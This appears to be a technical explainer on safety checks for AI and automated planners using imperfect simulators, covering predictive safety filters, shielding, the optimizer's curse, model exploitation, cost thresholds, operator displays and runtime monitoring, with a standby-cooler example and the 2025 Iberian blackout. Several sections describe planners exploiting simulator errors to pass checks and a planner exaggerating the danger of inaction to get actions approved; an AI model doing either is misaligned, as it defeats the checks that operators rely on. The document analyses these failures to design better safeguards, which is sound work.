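In model predictive control, a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again. Tube-based predictive control surrounds the planned course with a tube that contains, at each step, every state the errors could lead to. The planned course must stay far enough inside the limits for the whole tube to fit within them.

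Suppose a quantity has to stay between −5 and 5, with a one-step bound of 0.1. With L at 0.9, the plan must stay between −4.35 and 4.35 at the tenth step, and the limits for later steps never become tighter than −4 and 4. With L at 1.1, the tube is wider than the limits from the 19th step on, so the check would reject every plan that long. This is why tube-based methods normally include feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the limits on the actions, so that the controller always has enough range left for corrections.

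For the standby cooler, a one-step bound of 0.31 °C gives a tube that grows to 9.4 °C, which lowers the limit on the predicted temperature from 110 to 100.6 °C. The check then accepts sustained loads up to about 80.5 kW, just under the 81 kW the cooler can actually handle.

A tube needs a one-step bound that holds at every step and for every state inside the tube. If the bound fails in 0.5% of cases, the system may leave the tube during a long plan.

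Even a correct tube covers only the horizon, so a half-hour check would accept the 85 kW move that overheats the equipment later. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same problem for a robot whose plan ends at high speed just in front of an obstacle. Tube-based methods therefore require the plan and its tube to end inside a terminal set, a group of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

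### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter applies these conditions to an action that another planner has proposed. It looks for a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed one, stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set. If such a sequence exists, the filter allows the proposed action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that has a safe continuation. The planner can therefore be a neural network or a language model with no guarantees of its own. On the cooler, a filter with a correct tube could let the 85 kW load run at first and then trim it as the temperature approached 110 °C.

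Frauenknecht and colleagues' filter uses a group of neural networks as its simulator. It builds the tube from the random variation the networks estimate, and it bars plans from entering regions where the networks disagree too much. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that earlier filters of this kind lacked such a rule and often failed because the computer chose plans in regions where the networks were wrong.

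The proof assumes that the networks have no significant bias wherever they agree, so it does not cover an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by training data from a faulty sensor. In a test with a simulated pole on a cart, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated runs, but the calculation used constants that engineers would rarely know for a real system.

For the main trials, on a simulated pendulum, pole and drone, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler tube and left out the feedback, which removed the formal guarantee. The filter still led to far fewer violations than an earlier filter, and the planner learned its tasks about as well as it did without one. But solving the optimisation problem was slow, which they name as a main limitation.

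### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding is simpler because it prepares the safe continuation in advance. Bastani introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). The simulator applies the proposed action for one step and then runs a fixed fallback controller. The shield accepts the action only if the system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state where the fallback can keep it safe. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. The shield can also reject an action when the simulation takes too long.

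A state is called recoverable if the fallback works from it. If the fallback is to brake, for example, a robot's state is recoverable as long as the robot has enough room to stop. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why the method is safe when the simulator is exact. From a recoverable state, every accepted action leads to another recoverable state, and if an action is rejected, the fallback also keeps the system in a recoverable state. The same is true at every later step, so a system that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

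*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method can be too cautious. The method tests whether the system could switch to the fallback after one step, so it rejects plans where switching becomes possible only later. A related method called gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the plan if any of them works. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach the end of a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. With ordinary shielding, the robot kept going back to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it reached the goal, and the original plan stayed in control 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% under shielding.

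That freedom depends on longer predictions. In the hallway, ordinary shielding simulated 0.1 seconds of the plan and 12 seconds of the fallback, while gatekeeper simulated up to 10 seconds of the plan before the same fallback. An error that grows with time has longer to grow under gatekeeper, so a tube narrow enough for ordinary shielding may be too wide for gatekeeper.

### A fallback checked with the wrong model

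If the simulator is also wrong about the fallback, a shield can approve an action that leaves no safe fallback. Suppose the standby cooler carries 85 kW and a shield checks it every minute, using a coefficient of 1.00 when the true value is 0.90. The fallback is to cut the load to 82 kW.

After about 75 minutes, the equipment is at 109.9 °C. The simulator predicts that it will cool to 109.7 °C in the next minute, because in the simulator the equipment settles at 105 °C when running at 85 kW. The shield therefore allows another minute, and the equipment passes its 110 °C limit. The fallback then reduces the power to 82 kW, and the simulator predicts that the temperature will fall towards 102 °C. The real equipment settles at 111.1 °C at that power, so it stays over the limit. Frequent measurements do not prevent this, because each prediction starts from the right temperature but still goes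 in the wrong direction.

Adding the one-step bound of 0.31 °C to the first prediction gives 110.05 °C, and the shield stops the 85 kW load in time. This bound alone does not make the fallback safe, because the fallback simulation needs its own tube. That tube grows to 9.4 °C and gives a highest temperature of 111.4 °C. With it, the shield rejects the move at the start, while the equipment is still at 60 °C, because the plan has no working fallback.

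The trials used to set the error bound therefore have to include the fallback, such as emergency braking or sudden load shedding, where the simulator may be least accurate. Engineers can also choose a fallback that does not depend on the doubtful parameter. If the plant can do without the load for a while, removing it completely lets the equipment cool towards 20 °C whatever the coefficient.

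## Allowing for a planner that searches against the simulator

Engineers usually measure a simulator's error on actions they chose, often at random. A planner, however, keeps proposing actions until the simulator accepts one. An unsafe action passes only if the simulator wrongly predicts that it is safe, so the accepted actions are a biased sample. A simulator that is accurate on ordinary actions can therefore be much less accurate on the ones a planner has selected, even if the planner has no information about the simulator's errors.

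### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every action a planner can think of would take the equipment to 113 °C, 3 °C over its limit. The simulator's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 2 °C and are independent from one proposal to the next. A proposal passes only if the simulator reads at least 3 °C too low, which happens 6.7% of the time. If the planner can try 20 proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

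1 − (1 − 0.067)^20 = 75%.

The simulator's average error is still zero across all proposals, but it reads 3.9 °C too low on average for those that pass. An engineer who tested it on a thousand random actions would correctly find no bias, but that result would be a poor guide to the simulator's error on the action the plant is about to carry out.

To bring the total risk back to 6.7%, the check can pass each bad proposal at most 0.35% of the time. That requires an extra margin of 2.4 °C.

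| Proposals tried | Chance that at least one passes | Extra margin that restores 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | none |
| 3 | 19% | 1.0 °C |
| 20 | 75% | 2.4 °C |
| 100 | 99.9% | 3.4 °C |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4.6 °C |

These figures treat each retry as a random draw. A planner that receives the reason for each rejection, as Vyas and colleagues recommend, could find the simulator's errors sooner.

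### The optimizer's curse

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions. A program scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The test set was comparable to a simulator because it imperfectly predicted how well a change would work. Hu and Tang compared the scores with accuracy on 600 questions that the program never used for selection.

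When the program reused the same test questions in every round, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Most proposals after the first round made the instructions worse. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate was real, depending on the model and task.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem in business decisions, where managers estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. If three options are equally good and the estimates have independent errors, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With twenty options, the figure is 1.87. The overestimate is smaller when one option really is better, because luck then plays a smaller part in the choice. In a correction,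 Smith and Winkler (2007) raised their original figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives a similar bias for an optimiser that uses the same data to choose a decision and to score it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before comparing the options. Suppose a plant has twenty standby coolers whose coefficients vary around 1.00 kW/K with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a test measures each coefficient with a random error that has the same standard deviation. The planner wants to move 100 kW to the cooler with the highest measured coefficient, which is 1.132 on average. On average, half of that cooler's apparent advantage is measurement error, so its true coefficient averages 1.066. A simulator that uses the measured value predicts that the equipment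 will settle at 108 °C, but at the average true value it settles at 114 °C.

Bayesian calibration makes this correction automatically. The prior and the measurement are equally precise, so the posterior mean lies halfway between 1.00 and 1.132, at 1.066. If the prior is right, the posterior mean needs no further adjustment for the number of coolers the planner compared.

### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, often inside a simulator or a learned model of the world. *RENEW* (2026) describes how such a policy can find transitions that the model predicts incorrectly and earn high simulated rewards that it would not earn in the real environment. Researchers call this model exploitation.

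*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real system would reverse the order. Suppose a planner receives more reward for heavier loads but incurs a large penalty for overheating. With a coefficient of 1.00, the simulator ranks a load of 90 kW above one of 81 kW. On the real standby cooler, whose coefficient is 0.90, the 90 kW load overheats the equipment, so the order reverses.

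The paper proves that, except in trivial cases where every policy scores the same, a planner that can choose any policy, including one whose rule changes over time, can exploit the model unless the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does. This standard is very strict, because one reversed pair counts as exploitation even if the two policies are almost equally good. A simulation check can tolerate many reversals as long as it keeps unsafe actions out. The paper also defines a version with a tolerance, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to find a horizon short enough to rule out exploitation beyond that tolerance.

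Exploitation can still produce very large errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations to raise employment. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could change the expected employment rate. They trained prediction models on 33,000 past cases, had an optimiser assign 1,000 new refugees, and used the same models to estimate the gain. With a method from an earlier published study, the estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. The prediction models had passed the usual tests of accuracy and calibration.

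Another of their examples shows that this can happen without any random error. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a root-mean-square error of only 0.06. But an optimiser that maximises the line's prediction picks a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the real benefit is zero.

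Search does not always find such errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a planner that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum, and found only small differences over thirty test episodes. The paper suggests that the planner's short horizon and replanning at every step helped keep them small. The comparison covered only one task, and the learned model may have been unusually accurate on it.

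### Errors that candidates share

Twenty proposals are rarely independent. If they all move a load to the same cooler, a wrong coefficient affects all of them. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for errors that are partly shared by all the proposals, keeping the total standard deviation at 2 °C.

| Share of the error variance common to all proposals | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
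|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Half | 41% |
| Nine tenths | 17% |
| All | 6.7% |

In Hu and Tang's experiments, about half of the variance was common to all the candidates in a round, because the program compared them with the same current version on the same questions. Retries therefore add less risk than they would if the candidates were independent, and a margin calculated by assuming independence is larger than necessary.

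But when the error is the same for every proposal, the check either rejects all twenty bad proposals or passes them all. The table also assumes that the simulator is right on average. If it reads 4 °C too low for every action, on top of a random error of 2 °C, the first bad proposal passes 69% of the time, so limiting retries hardly helps. The standby cooler is an extreme case, because its simulator passes every load between 81 and 90 kW on the first attempt.

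### Fewer attempts and wider margins

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of proposals. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a system that plans work for robotic production lines and allows three candidates per batch. In the independent example, allowing three proposals instead of twenty cuts the risk from 75% to 19%.

The limit must count everything the planner has tried against the simulator, including trials it never submits. The agent that won the 2020 power-grid competition simulated 100 candidate actions before choosing one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have trained on millions of simulated steps before its first proposal. If the check uses the same simulator as the training, even that first proposal is the result of a long search against that simulator.

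Engineers can instead let the margin grow with the number of candidates, but this blocks more safe actions. An action that would actually take the equipment to 105 °C fails the check 0.6% of the time with no extra margin, 10% of the time with the margin for 20 candidates, and 21% of the time with the margin for 100.

The calculated margin also relies on the errors following a bell curve far from the average, where engineers have few measurements. Suppose that for 1% of actions the simulator leaves out a mechanism and predicts temperatures 20 °C too low. A margin of 2.4 °C would not stop those actions. The chance of trying at least one of them is 18% in 20 random attempts and 63% in 100.

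Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules, including one that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably improved the final result over complete runs. But they were aiming for higher average accuracy, so a stricter rule could still be worthwhile where a single false acceptance would cause serious harm.

### A final check on a different model

Engineers can also reserve a second simulator for checking the final proposal, so that the planner never searches against it. In the independent example, a bad action that has passed the first simulator has only a 6.7% chance of passing an equally accurate second one, which reduces the total risk from 75% to 5%. If the two simulators share half of their error variance, that chance is 27% and the total risk is about 21%.

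A final check on a second simulator works only if failing it ends the search. If the planner can keep trying, it is searching against both simulators. With 1,000 attempts, the chance that some bad action passes both is 99%, even if the simulators' errors are independent.

The second model also needs different assumptions, because new data alone may not be enough. Bastani and colleagues used models trained on resampled data to evaluate the refugee assignments. The false gain was as large as before with one type of model, smaller but still large with another, and almost gone with a third, although the third type gave sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation. Entirely separate data would not help in the dose example, because a second straight line would be the same as the first. Yet of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues reviewed in the journal *Management Science*, 35 evaluated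 a decision with exactly the same model that had produced it.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias from their reported gains by scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 new questions, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This worked because each new question was a real test of the instructions. New random draws from a simulator remove the effect of luck in the earlier draws, but they don't remove any bias in the simulator itself.

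Ko and Lin warn that several checks can all accept the same error if they rely on the same biased simulation results. Their system checks the wording and meaning of a request, simulates the plan, tests the simulated output against limits and passes complete results to a person for review. They tested it on virtual lines that sort surgical instruments. In one test, the instruction was to handle everything except scissors first, but a language model turned it into a first-come, first-served rule. The simulation ran the wrong rule and reported no deviation from it. The plan failed only because the line was too slow.

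All four test records that reached the final human review passed it. However, they came from only three simulation runs, and the reviewers saw evidence from the same simulator used to approve the plans. Ko and Lin therefore call for independent physical measurements and for tests that use a model with known errors to measure how many bad plans get through.

### Keeping the planner where the simulator is reliable

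If engineers know which conditions a simulator models poorly, they can train the planner to avoid them. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a neural network in a simulator to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in place.

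Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some plasma conditions badly. During training, they used penalties and stopped the simulation when the plasma entered those conditions, so the network could not earn rewards by exploiting them. They called this "learned-region avoidance". They also varied uncertain plasma properties and added measurement noise and delays to the simulation.

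The network then controlled the real plasma without further training. In the first demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the position of the plasma's edge, compared with reasonable targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. These results reflect all the precautions together, so they do not show how much the avoidance contributed.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, later improved the accuracy of the plasma shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks by at least two-thirds. They also ran the new controllers on TCV. By October 2026, researchers had demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning on at least four other tokamaks, including DIII-D in the United States and EAST in China, according to Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026),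 in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*.

Adishchev and colleagues trained a controller for EAST but tested it only in the simulator used for training, which they assumed to be verified. The controller formed the desired type of plasma in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios. Almost every version they trained stretched the plasma much faster than its targets required. They suggest this makes the change of shape smoother and more stable. A test on EAST or in an independent simulator could show whether a real plasma would respond the same way.

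This kind of avoidance requires engineers to know where the simulator fails. When they don't, they can penalise actions that are far from the available data or for which several models give different predictions. This misses any error that the data and all the models share. A strong penalty can also rule out unusual actions needed in an emergency.

### Calibration on the planner's own proposals

The most direct approach is to measure the simulator's error on the actions the planner selects. Engineers can let the planner complete many searches, carry out the final proposal from each in a setting where a failure would do no harm, and record the error. They can then calculate a bound from these errors as they would from any other set of trials, counting each search as one trial however many retries it contains. In the example with the 113 °C actions, this would reveal the average error of 3.9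 °C that random tests miss.

In ordinary operation, however, the plant carries out only the proposals that pass the check. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) shows how learning from records of accepted proposals alone can make decisions too cautious. It describes an investor whose projects are equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 1. Suppose each project costs 0.4, and the estimate of its earnings is exactly right half the time and a random number otherwise. Across all projects, the estimates are correct on average.

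But the investor sees results only for accepted projects, where the estimates are 0.1 too high on average. After subtracting 0.1 from every estimate, the investor accepts only projects with higher estimates, which are even more inflated. The correction settles at 0.133, and the investor rejects every project with an estimate below 0.533, although the best policy would be to accept everything above 0.3. A simulation check that sets its margin in the same way could block many safe actions.

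Engineers can reduce this problem by also testing a random selection of rejected proposals, on a test rig or at a reduced load. They need to let the correction vary with the predicted value, because high and low estimates are wrong by different amounts. A new version of the planner, like an updated controller, needs new trials.

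## Deciding what to do with an uncertain verdict

With the standby cooler untested, the 85 kW move has a 13% chance of overheating the equipment. Besides accepting or rejecting the move, operators can usually move a smaller load, begin the move in a way they can reverse, run a test, wait for more data or refer the decision to a person. The best choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how long the plant can wait.

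### The costs of a wrong verdict

Let p be the probability that an action is unsafe. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance, meaning the extra loss from carrying out an unsafe action instead of rejecting it, and R the cost of a false rejection, the extra loss from blocking a safe one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

p × A < (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p < R ÷ (A + R).

Suppose overheating would cause €1 million of damage, and rejecting the move means cutting the load and losing €50,000 of production. Then A is €950,000, R is €50,000 and the threshold is 5%, so the check should reject the move. The 5% threshold comes from these costs, so a plant with different costs needs a different one.

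Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Suppose operators can't cut the load, and the cooler now carrying it is failing. If the load stays, there is a 30% chance that the equipment will overheat. The expected loss is €300,000 if the load stays and €133,000 if it moves. Operators should move it, although the 13% risk of moving is far above the 5% limit, because the threshold is now 30%, the risk of leaving the load where it is.

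This comparison needs a trustworthy estimate of what happens if nothing is done. If the planner supplies that estimate, it can get almost any action approved by exaggerating the danger of waiting. An error that affects both predictions equally, such as a wrong reading of the cooling water's temperature, may partly cancel in the comparison, but an error in the standby cooler's coefficient affects only one prediction, so it does not cancel.

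### Smaller and reversible actions

If operators can divide the load, they can move part of it and cut the rest. Moving 76 kW has a 0.09% chance of overheating the equipment. If cutting part of the load costs a proportionate share of the €50,000 for cutting all of it, cutting the other 9 kW costs about €5,300, and the total expected loss is about €6,200. The 0.09% estimate relies on the far tail of a bell curve, where nobody has data, so a cautious engineer might move a somewhat smaller load.

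A reversible first step limits the harm from a wrong prediction and produces data. Suppose the equipment starts at 60 °C and operators move the full 85 kW but keep the old cooler ready to take the load back. After 30 minutes, the simulator predicts 88.4 °C using a coefficient of 1.00, but the equipment is at 94.4 °C because the true coefficient is 0.90. Operators have about 45 minutes to return the load before the temperature reaches 110 °C. If they have already shut down and drained the old cooler, the move is no longer reversible, even if the plan labels it reversible.

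Waiting helps only if informative data will arrive. In the 2003 blackout, a phone call was enough to settle whether the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service. But an idle cooler produces no data on its coefficient, however long operators wait.

### The value of a test

Suppose engineers put 60 kW on the standby cooler and measure the settled temperature with an error of 0.5 °C (one standard deviation). Averaging about 14 readings from the earlier thermometer would give this precision if the errors are independent. When the coefficient is near 1.00 kW/K, a change of 0.01 kW/K shifts the temperature at 60 kW by 0.6 °C, so the test measures the coefficient with an error of about 0.008 kW/K.

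The temperature rise is proportional to the load, so an error of 0.5 °C at 60 kW becomes 0.5 × 85 ÷ 60, or 0.7 °C, in the prediction for 85 kW. Before the test, the standard deviation of that prediction was about 4 °C. On this cooler, the test would give a reading near 86.7 °C and a prediction of about 114 °C for the 85 kW move. Operators would reject the move and could then send the cooler about 80 kW.

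The value of a test is the expected loss of the best choice without it, minus the expected loss when operators can act on its result. The table uses the costs above and the prior for similar coolers, and again assumes that operators can cut the load.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Move all 85 kW now | €133,000 |
| Cut the whole load | €50,000 |
| Test at 60 kW, then move or cut the whole load | €10,500, plus the cost of delay |
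| Move 76 kW and cut the rest | €6,200 |
| Test at 60 kW, then choose how much to move | €500, plus the cost of delay |

If the load is a single machine that operators can't run at part power, the test is worth almost €40,000. The equipment needs about two hours to settle, so the test is worth running if delay costs less than about €20,000 an hour. If operators can divide the load, the test is worth less than €6,000, because moving 76 kW is a good option even without the test. If the proposal had been to move only 75 kW, a perfect test would be worth only about €400, since the result would hardly ever change the decision.

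All these values assume that the cooler's formula is right. Suppose a coolant valve opens wider as the load grows and is fully open at 80 kW. Above that load, each extra kilowatt raises the temperature by 3 °C instead of 1 °C. For a cooler with a coefficient of 1.00, the 60 kW test would give 80 °C with or without this fault. The simulator would predict 105 °C at 85 kW, with an uncertainty of 0.7 °C, but the equipment would reach 115 °C.

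Even a thousand tests at 60 kW would not reveal the valve. At 82 kW, the equipment would settle at 106 °C instead of the predicted 102 °C, so one test would reveal it while keeping the equipment below its temperature limit. Engineers should therefore raise the load in steps as they approach untested conditions, even when the calculated uncertainty is already small.

### Choosing which experiments to run

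*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when an organisation that already has a simulator should also experiment on the real system. It divides the simulator's error into two main parts. The first, which a randomised trial can measure, comes from confounding in the operating logs and from changes in conditions since the data were collected.

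The second part comes from the form of the simulator. Parikh and colleagues say no further experiment can reduce it, but that is true only while the form stays the same. No value of the coefficient can represent a saturated valve, but a test at 82 kW would show engineers that the formula needs another term.

They also distinguish errors by where they occur. A policy that updates the simulator from everyday results will eventually correct errors in the states it visits, but it may never correct errors elsewhere because it collects no data there. Their proof uses a chain of states in which the simulator's only error is to underestimate the reward at the far end. A planner that always takes the best-looking action never goes to the end, so it loses the same reward however long it operates.

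Their method, Fisher-SEP, uses the simulator to decide where to experiment. It starts with a target policy and calculates how strongly each uncertain quantity affects that policy's predicted value. In the simplest version, each quantity adds the following amount to the variance of the prediction:

sensitivity² ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + n × information per trial)

Here n is the number of trials that measure the quantity. For the standby cooler, the sensitivity is 85 °C per kW/K and the prior variance is 0.05². With no trials, the standard deviation is 4.25 °C. A 60 kW trial provides (60 ÷ 0.5)², or 14,400, units of information and reduces the standard deviation to 0.70 °C. A trial to measure how fast the equipment heats up would not reduce it, because the settled temperature does not depend on the heating rate.

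Fisher-SEP therefore chooses experiments to reduce uncertainty about a plan's value, which is closely related to the decision but not the same. For a 75 kW move, the method would still calculate a large reduction in variance from the 60 kW trial, even though the trial would almost never change the verdict.

The method also depends on what the engineers list as uncertain. Parikh and colleagues give every combination of state and action its own uncertain values, so the method would select an experiment at an important untested load. If all loads shared one coefficient, the 60 kW trial would leave almost no uncertainty to reduce, and the method would miss the valve.

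### Vending machines and HIV testing

Parikh and colleagues tried the method on two simulated problems, which they describe as illustrations rather than models of real programmes. In the first, an operator stocks five vending machines. Past operators knew where demand was high and stocked accordingly, but their knowledge is missing from the data. At two machines, the simulator captures only 39% to 47% of the true demand. Sales can't exceed stock, so when a machine sells out, the sales data don't show the unmet demand.

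The table shows earnings as a percentage of what a planner with full knowledge would earn.

| Strategy | 100 days | 800 days | 1,600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the simulator | 89.0% | 48.6% | 37.7% |
| Update it from ordinary sales | 89.0% | 66.8% | 70.7% |
| Experiment first (Fisher-SEP) | 76.6% | 68.8% | 75.3% |

Experimenting cost money early on and paid off only over a long period. An operator who planned to replace the machines within a year would have done better without it.

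In the second problem, eight teams test for HIV on a grid of 40 zones, split into two regions by a wall with one opening. Clinics have never collected data from the far region. The simulated prevalence there is 2%, but the true prevalence in one cluster is 30%. Teams that updated the simulator from their own results rarely crossed the wall, and after 400 days they had found 58.1% as many cases as a planner with full knowledge. Fisher-SEP sent teams across within days and reached 85.2%. Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible model at each step, reached 76.9%. Fisher-SEP restricted its experiments to routes the teams could travel and Thompson sampling did not, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing experiments well.

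A revised version of the paper, *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, weakens the case for letting the simulator pick the experiments. Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days under many kinds of change. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and a widespread change was invisible in ordinary sales data, planned experiments typically earned 72% more than that policy, while updating without experiments earned 51% more. But choosing tests by their simulated benefit did no better than placing them at random. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating what testing would cost.

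A fixed budget also made the planned experiments much safer than open-ended exploration. When mistakes caused large losses and nothing had changed, the experiments usually reduced earnings by about 2%, while Thompson sampling reduced them by 87% to 96%.

A vending machine's operator can randomise freely because an empty machine does no lasting harm, but reactor engineers can randomise only among actions that stay safe under every plausible model, which may leave the most doubtful conditions untested. AI agents might help design such tests. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents plan experiments with a deliberately flawed simulator, whereas the similar benchmarks it reviews assume the simulator is correct.

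### What an operator needs to see

A person can add to the check only if they have information or judgement that the software lacks. A screen that shows "accepted, 105 °C" gives an operator little reason to disagree. Suppose the cooler with the hidden valve fault has passed its 60 kW test, and the planner now proposes the 85 kW move. A more useful display would show the following.

| Item | Display for the 85 kW move |
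|---|---|
| Margin | 5 °C below the 110 °C limit |
| Range | 103.6 to 106.4 °C, if the formula is right |
| Validity region | tested at 60 kW only; this move is 25 kW beyond that |
| Age of data | cooler test three weeks old; water temperature one minute old |

The margin and the range both look reassuring here. The operator can learn of the problem with the valve only from the validity region, and can tell that fouling may have built up since the test only from the test's age. They also need to know what will happen if they reject the move and how long they have to decide.

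Experiments suggest that showing people an AI system's uncertainty is more likely to change which advice they accept than to improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, people who saw confidence scores were more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. In another, hedged wording made people accept less of both the good and the bad advice and did not make them more accurate.

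Longer explanations are not a reliable remedy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, cites earlier findings that people over-rely on AI more when the task is harder and when the explanations are more elaborate. The cases that a simulation check would refer to a person are difficult ones with a long justification.

Before relying on human review, a plant can test whether its operators catch wrong verdicts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) recorded operators' decisions before and after they used an AI interface, then separated cases where they rightly adopted the AI's advice from cases where they abandoned a correct judgement of their own. A plant could run a similar test on a training simulator by mixing some false acceptances into the verdicts and counting how many its operators catch. This count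 would help distinguish careful reviewers from people who approve everything, which an approval rate alone can't do.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in the design of the prediction system, or else either training them to read its uncertainty estimates or having software flag unreliable predictions. When uncertainty is high, it advises operators to trigger a safety barrier rather than refrain from acting, with an independent emergency shutdown as the last defence. This is sensible for a gas leak, where shutting down is usually safe, but a power grid has no equivalent safe shutdown because disconnecting equipment can start a blackout.

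### Switching faster than the analysis

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a rapid rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, examines how the grid's operators worked that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities affected by the blackout, paid for the review and supplied some of its data. Both run power stations in Spain, so they have an interest in how investigators divide responsibility between generators and the grid operator.

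The grid operator's staff made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Many involved shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power (the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage but does no useful work). In one ten-minute period, staff disconnected 17 reactors, connected five power lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

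Control rooms commonly use contingency analysis, as MISO did in 2003. EPRI notes that these tools tend to run every five, ten or fifteen minutes. At the rate of that ten-minute period, operators would make about 12 changes between runs on a five-minute cycle. Each report would be out of date, and the grid could be at high risk without anyone knowing. Some effects are also delayed, because transformers that feed local networks typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before adjusting. Operators therefore normally pause between switching actions to see what each one has done.

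This is a general risk, and nobody has shown that it caused the blackout. EPRI points out that the public reports do not document which analysis tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

Acting slowly was also dangerous. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, found that only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch each reactor by hand and could not connect the rest in time. The first of the three major losses of generation came at 12:32:57, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were lost 24 seconds later, too soon for anyone to have run a simulation, read the result and acted on it.

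The two reviews disagree about some of the earlier actions. ENTSO-E says operators successfully damped the power swings that morning, and that this raised the voltage but kept it within the permitted range. EPRI estimates damping was close to zero during the swings, and argues that operators treated the symptoms and left the cause in place. It says grid operators elsewhere typically respond to such stress by starting fast hydroelectric units, which add damping and voltage control. Neither review is fully independent. Spain's grid operator had a representative on the ENTSO-E panel, although ENTSO-E chose the panel's chairs from two unaffected operators.

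According to pv magazine, the final report found that operators also could not see in real time the difference between the reactive power the grid required and the amount generators were supplying. Without that information, they would have had trouble judging a predicted voltage margin, because the margin depends on generators supplying the reactive power the model assumes.

An AI planner could make the timing problem worse, because it can propose actions much faster than a person can switch reactors. Each verdict applies only to the state from which the simulation started, so it should expire once another action or fault changes that state significantly. If a plan needs several quick steps, the check should simulate the whole sequence, including the delayed responses, before the first step. If the tools can't keep up and the grid is stable enough to wait, the planner should slow down. If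 the grid isn't stable enough, operators need actions that they have already checked for that kind of emergency, and automatic equipment for those that must happen within seconds.

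## Comparing predictions with outcomes during execution

Once operators start carrying out an accepted action, runtime monitoring compares the incoming measurements with the prediction that led to its acceptance, so that operators can stop the action if the two differ too much. Like a validation test, runtime monitoring uses residuals, but it has only the few that have arrived so far.

### A monitor for the standby cooler

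Before the action starts, the software stores the whole predicted course along with the starting state, the parameter values, the assumed load and cooling-water temperature, and the prepared fallback. During execution, it subtracts the stored prediction from each measurement and compares the difference, or residual, with a threshold. If the residual crosses the threshold, the fallback takes over or an operator decides whether to stop.

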